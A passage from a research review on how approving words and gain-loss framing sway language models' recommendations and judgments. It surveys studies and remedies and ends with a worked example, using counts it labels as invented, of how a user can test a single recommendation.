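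With one of the tuning methods, though, all four combinations of model and data converged on replies that made them appear to strike about the same balance between honesty and kindness. The experiment also started from instruction-tuned models, as Christian and colleagues' training did, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama may not come entirely from pretraining.

Preference data may change wording more easily than opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stances on topics such as immigration during later training. Instruction tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. One dataset made a small Llama model more neutral on immigration, while another made it more supportive. Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the stances very little.

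Bhatia and colleagues found a likely reason in the preference data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone. When they instead paired answers with opposite stances, one common tuning method moved the models substantially, especially towards stances they already held. Another method, which penalises drift from the starting model, barely moved them. Training on ordinary preference data could therefore make a model favour uplifting wording while having little effect on which policy it recommends.

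The example answers used in instruction tuning could also create a preference for approving words, separately from pretraining and raters' comparisons. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) provides similar evidence for gambles. It found no systematic change in Olmo 3's risky choices from preference tuning or the reinforcement learning after it, and suggests that the differences between versions arose mainly during instruction tuning.

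### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments gave a model the same option under both a fashionable and a plain description. Most used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, some of them several years old. A researcher could compare the two descriptions by running the swap test on one model at every stage of its training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a suitable set of 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model and versions saved after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

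The model would choose between the furniture maker's two plans for handling quotes, in both orders and with a stated goal such as cutting costs. The labels would come from four groups:

| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | "an excellent plan" | "a peerless plan" |
| Neutral | "a written plan" | "a paginated plan" |

Each group would need dozens of words, because any single word has its own peculiarities. Readers' ratings would supply the valence, and the researcher would count frequency in Olmo's own training text. The label's effect in log-odds, w, then splits into parts:

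w = a + f × F + v × V

F is 1 for a common word and 0 for a rare one, and V is 1 for an approving word and 0 for a neutral one. The parameter a is the effect of having any label, and f and v are the separate effects of frequency and approval.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* by comparing sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. They calculated how much more often the paired words occurred together in pretraining text than chance would predict. With word frequency held constant, stronger associations went with stronger stereotyped preferences from early in pretraining, and later training largely preserved this link. A researcher could apply the same method to "innovative" and phrases that recommend something.

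The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the preference | Base model | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency in pretraining | f is positive, v is near zero | f stays about the same relative to merit |
| Association in pretraining | v is positive, even for rare words | v stays about the same relative to merit |
| Repetition of the usual advice | f and v are near zero | Both stay near zero |
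| Example answers | v is near zero | v rises after instruction tuning |
| Raters' taste for approving wording | v is near zero | v rises after preference tuning |

Comparing the label's effect with that of merit matters because later training can make a model more decisive about everything. Suppose that merit adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the better plan and an approving label adds 0.2 to whichever plan carries it. The model then chooses the better plan 65% of the time when that plan has the label and 55% when the rival has it. If training triples both effects, the shares become 86% and 65%. The gap grows from 10 points to 21, but the label's effect is still half that of merit. Raters' taste for familiar text could produce this pattern. If training triples only the label's effect, the shares become 73% and 45%, so the model picks the worse plan 55% of the time when that plan has the label.

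The researcher would have to score every stage the same way and include a few unrelated choices in the prompt, given what happened with base Mistral. The researcher should also check that the base model can pick an obviously better plan without labels. If it can't, a wording effect near zero means only that it didn't understand the task.

Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so a change after preference tuning may depend on the instruction tuning before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, which omit some stages and reverse the order of others. The Olmo set also includes six versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. If approving words gained influence in these versions too, raters' comparisons couldn't explain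 the gain.

Olmo's preference data are a weakness because GPT, rather than a person, chose the better answer in some of the pairs. To test the influence of human raters' taste, the researcher would need to add a version tuned on human comparisons.

Even a clear preference in the base model would leave the cause uncertain, since approving words differ from neutral ones in many ways. The researcher could avoid this problem by using made-up adjectives, much as Zajonc used nonsense words. They would continue the base model's pretraining on text that contained some of these adjectives often and others rarely. Half of the common adjectives and half of the rare ones would appear in praise, and the rest in neutral descriptions. The swap test would then use the adjectives as labels. If the model chose options labeled with adjectives from praise more often than options labeled with equally common adjectives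 from neutral text, association in pretraining would be enough to create the preference without any rater.

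## Whether prompts, context and reasoning reduce the effect

People who use a language model usually can't change its training, but they can give it more facts, ask it to reason, warn it about wording, rewrite the descriptions, or ask again in a different form. Researchers have tried all five, mostly on gain and loss wording, such as "200 people are saved" and "400 people will die" when 600 are at risk. Approving vocabulary is related but different, so a remedy for one may fail for the other. A gain description can be restated as a loss using the same facts, while "innovative" has no such counterpart and can be deleted without losing any facts.

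### More information

An approving word should matter less when the prompt already contains the facts that the word might hint at. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested a similar idea for gain and loss wording in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In each of their four scenarios, a safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and a risky option kept either everything or nothing. Depending on the condition, a model either had no information cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven before choosing. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The six models made 11,519 choices in all.

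The table shows the framing gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option when the prompt was worded in terms of gains than in terms of losses. "Swayed" means the gap is at least 10 points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. "Within" means the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
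| GPT-4.1 | 62, swayed | 11, swayed | 6, inconclusive | 4, within |
| GPT-4o | 41, swayed | 15, swayed | 9, inconclusive | 6, inconclusive |
| Qwen3 235B | 69, swayed | 2, within | 7, inconclusive | 10, swayed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27, swayed | 17, swayed | 9, inconclusive | 7, inconclusive |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79, swayed | 44, swayed | 28, swayed | 32, swayed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60, swayed | 36, swayed | 59, swayed | 66, swayed |

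Of the 18 combinations with cards, only 2 fell within the threshold, 10 were still swayed and 6 were inconclusive. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of the 18, but the cards may have reduced the influence of the wording less than this suggests. Most of the details on them counted against the gamble. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs, so the cards could increase safe choices mainly under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the wording kept its full influence. Gemini may be an example. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7 with four cards, but the estimated effect of loss wording on its log-odds was −2.1 both times. Adding cards also turned a single question into a two-step exchange, which could have changed the answers by itself.

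For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the disease outbreak scenario. Without it, their gaps were at most 3 points at every card limit. "400 people will die" may not be an exact counterpart of "200 people are saved", since the second leaves out what happens to the others.

Romasanta and colleagues likewise found that giving the models more detail about a company had limited effect on their advice. In Lerer's pilot, however, GPT-4o reversed its advice when the prompt described a specific organisation. The amount of information may matter less than whether it clearly favours one option.

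### Reasoning before the answer

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared how 20 models choose between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, hardly responded to gain and loss wording or to the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to both. Comparisons within open model families suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains this difference.

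This is compatible with the card study, which included no reasoning models and switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. The gambles also suited models that calculate. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a model that compares averages will take it. The loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The gamble loses 4,000 on average, so the same model will choose the certain loss. The two versions have different outcomes, not just different wording, so a consistent model should switch. In the card scenarios with exact odds, both options keep 200 of the 600 on average, so arithmetic can't settle the choice and wording might sway a reasoning model too.

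*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for a "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on 240 medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each prompt had two versions, which might give a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. The answer changed between versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was about a third for GPT-5 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had hardly responded to wording in the gambles. Almost all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases changed between "yes" and "no". Wording may therefore have little effect on reasoning models when they can calculate an answer, but more when they have to judge whether the odds are good enough.

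Asking an ordinary model to show its reasoning helps less reliably. In the gambling study, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to the choice with the higher average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that gain. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) required step-by-step analysis from five LLM judges, and only Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters clearly improved, by 7.3 points.

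### Instructions to ignore the wording

Telling a model to disregard wording is easy, but it mostly works poorly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing style still affected two models' grades after the prompt told them not to penalise it, though the bias might have been larger without the instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared results with and without an instruction on a smaller set of decisions. Changes of category fell from 34.2% to 22.8% when the prompt said to work out both probabilities and base the advice on them.

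Telling a model to ignore information can increase that information's effect on its answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without race and gender in the prompt. Including these details moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" by 3.85 on average. The difference grew to 4.64 when the prompt told the model to ignore the details, and to 9.24 when it asked what the model would have decided without knowing them. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, even though they moved individual decisions further from those the model made without the details.

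Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested something closer to approving vocabulary. They reworded moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to appeal to particular values, so that "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". Three small models changed their choice in 36% to 47% of cases, compared with 18% to 22% after a plain paraphrase. Dropping "harmful" arguably also removes a claim, so not all of this is a wording effect. In another test, the researchers described a model's original choice in long-term language and the rival option in short-term language. The models switched to the rival in 23% to 38% of cases, again more often than after a paraphrase, so long-term language is not always an advantage.

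Across all types of rewording, telling the models to judge objectively raised the rate of changed choices from 22–32% to 51–53%. Step-by-step reasoning also raised it. Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so the instruction may have made these models' answers more random rather than more sensitive to wording.

More specific warnings have worked better for LLM judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming and describing one bias, a tendency to favour appeals to authority, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 from 51% to 75%. When the model criticised its first verdict for favouring long answers and then judged again, its accuracy on that bias rose from 76% to 92%. A user would need to know which bias to name, though, and a judge warned about praise might mark down a praised option that deserves to win.

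### Rewriting the description first

The most effective remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested was to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every prompt. Changes of category fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% they found when they repeated a question. The remedy works largely by removing the difference between the two prompts.

The equivalent for approving vocabulary is to delete the praise and replace each plan's name with a description of what it does. For example, "augmentation" becomes "a clerk checks each quote". If an approving phrase stands for a real advantage, the rewriter should state that advantage.

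The model that chooses should not see the original description. Christian and Mazor put a redacted description after the full one in the same conversation and told the model to consider only the redacted text. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by 7.25, nearly twice the difference with no remedy. A new conversation containing only the redacted text avoids this problem because the model can't respond to words it never receives. Their experiments concerned race, gender and users' opinions, but this reasoning applies equally to words like "innovative".

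Rewriting does nothing about a preference for the policy itself, such as a leaning towards keeping people involved.

### Changing the model

Developers can also retrain reward models on altered pairs of answers, which reduced the models' preference for jargon and vagueness. Hwang and colleagues developed VALIGN, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. VALIGN first prompts the model to step back from the presentation and follow its core values. It then pushes the model's internal state in a direction taken from the model's response to a question about those values. Finally, it removes the components that vivid or time-related wording was found to shift most.

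VALIGN cut the rate of changed choices from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen, and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. The remaining rates are roughly what a paraphrase alone produced in the unmodified models. But Hwang and colleagues built the method around the same kinds of wording they tested it on, so it may not work as well on praise. By tying a model more closely to its values, VALIGN might also make a model that already leans towards collaboration recommend it more consistently, including to companies that should compete.

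### What a stable answer justifies

Vardi and Sedoc classify recommendations by how consistent they remain as the question changes. They first check whether a recommendation stays consistent when the question is repeated, reordered, inverted and reworded. They then test it on eight narrower versions of the question, and finally on eight wider or related ones. A question about managers might become one about HR managers, and then one about all employees. A recommendation that changes for HR managers may still be right for managers in general, but the user should find out which kind of manager is involved. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 recommendations, 75 stayed consistent through the first set of tests, and 36 through all three.

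The stability of a model's answer across repeats and rewordings is still somewhat informative. For six of the seven models, people agreed significantly more with one another on questions where the model's answer was more stable. Vardi and Sedoc also used a separate set of questions for which experts had identified the better option in advance. Whenever a model's answer to one of these stayed the same throughout, it matched the experts' choice.

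But a model that gives the same answer whatever the context would pass every test. So would a model biased towards the word "innovative", because the descriptions stay the same in every test. A stable answer therefore justifies treating the recommendation as the model's real preference, but showing that the preference is a good one requires other evidence.

Even leading models often judge inconsistently when the order of two answers is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of copies of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. A consistent judge should prefer the same copy in either order, or call a tie both times. The best judge was inconsistent in 24.4% of comparisons, and the average was 31.4%.

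Soumik, by contrast, found almost no order bias in five judges, but used a different measure. The judges compared two identical answers, and Soumik measured how much more often they picked the first than the second, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Ai and colleagues counted every inconsistent verdict. A judge that often changes its verdict but favours neither position would score well on Soumik's measure but badly on Ai and colleagues' measure. Inconsistent verdicts matter more to someone relying on a single recommendation, because errors can't cancel out in a single answer.

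### Checking one recommendation

Suppose the furniture maker wants the lowest total cost. The clerk's plan costs $90,000 a year, plus about $5,000 for the mistakes that get through. The automatic plan costs $40,000, and its mistakes might cost anything from $30,000 to $70,000. The model has recommended the clerk's plan, which the prompt called "innovative, future-ready". The furniture maker can check this recommendation in five steps:

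1. State the goal and the facts, and delete the praise.
2. Ask 40 times, in a new conversation each time, with each plan listed first in half of them.
3. Repeat this with the phrase attached to the clerk's plan, and again with it attached to the automatic plan.
4. Without the phrase, ask which plan to avoid.
5. Change a fact that ought to settle the matter, and ask again.

The counts below are invented.

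| Version of the question | Result in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| No phrase | 21 choose the clerk's plan |
| Phrase on the clerk's plan | 24 choose the clerk's plan |
| Phrase on the automatic plan | 18 choose the clerk's plan |
| No phrase, which plan to avoid | 18 name the clerk's plan |
| No phrase, automatic plan's mistakes cost $120,000 | 38 choose the clerk's plan |

Moving the phrase changed the clerk's share from 60% to 45%. That 15-point gap is ambiguous because the margin of error with 40 runs per version is about 22 points. The phrase could be raising an option's share by as much as 37 points or lowering it by as much as 7. If the clerk had been chosen in 34 of the 40 runs before the move and 10 after it, the phrase would clearly have been determining the recommendation, and the furniture maker should have ignored the original one. About 200 runs per version would reduce the margin to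 roughly 10 points.

The furniture maker probably doesn't need them. Without the phrase, the model chose the clerk's plan 21 times and named it as the plan to avoid 18 times, close to the 19 that consistent answers would give. It evidently doesn't clearly favor either plan, so a single recommendation is little more informative than a coin toss, whatever effect the phrase had. The model does respond to the cost of mistakes when that cost is high enough to decide the question. The furniture maker would learn more by running the software for a month, with the clerk checking every quote and recording what each error would have cost.
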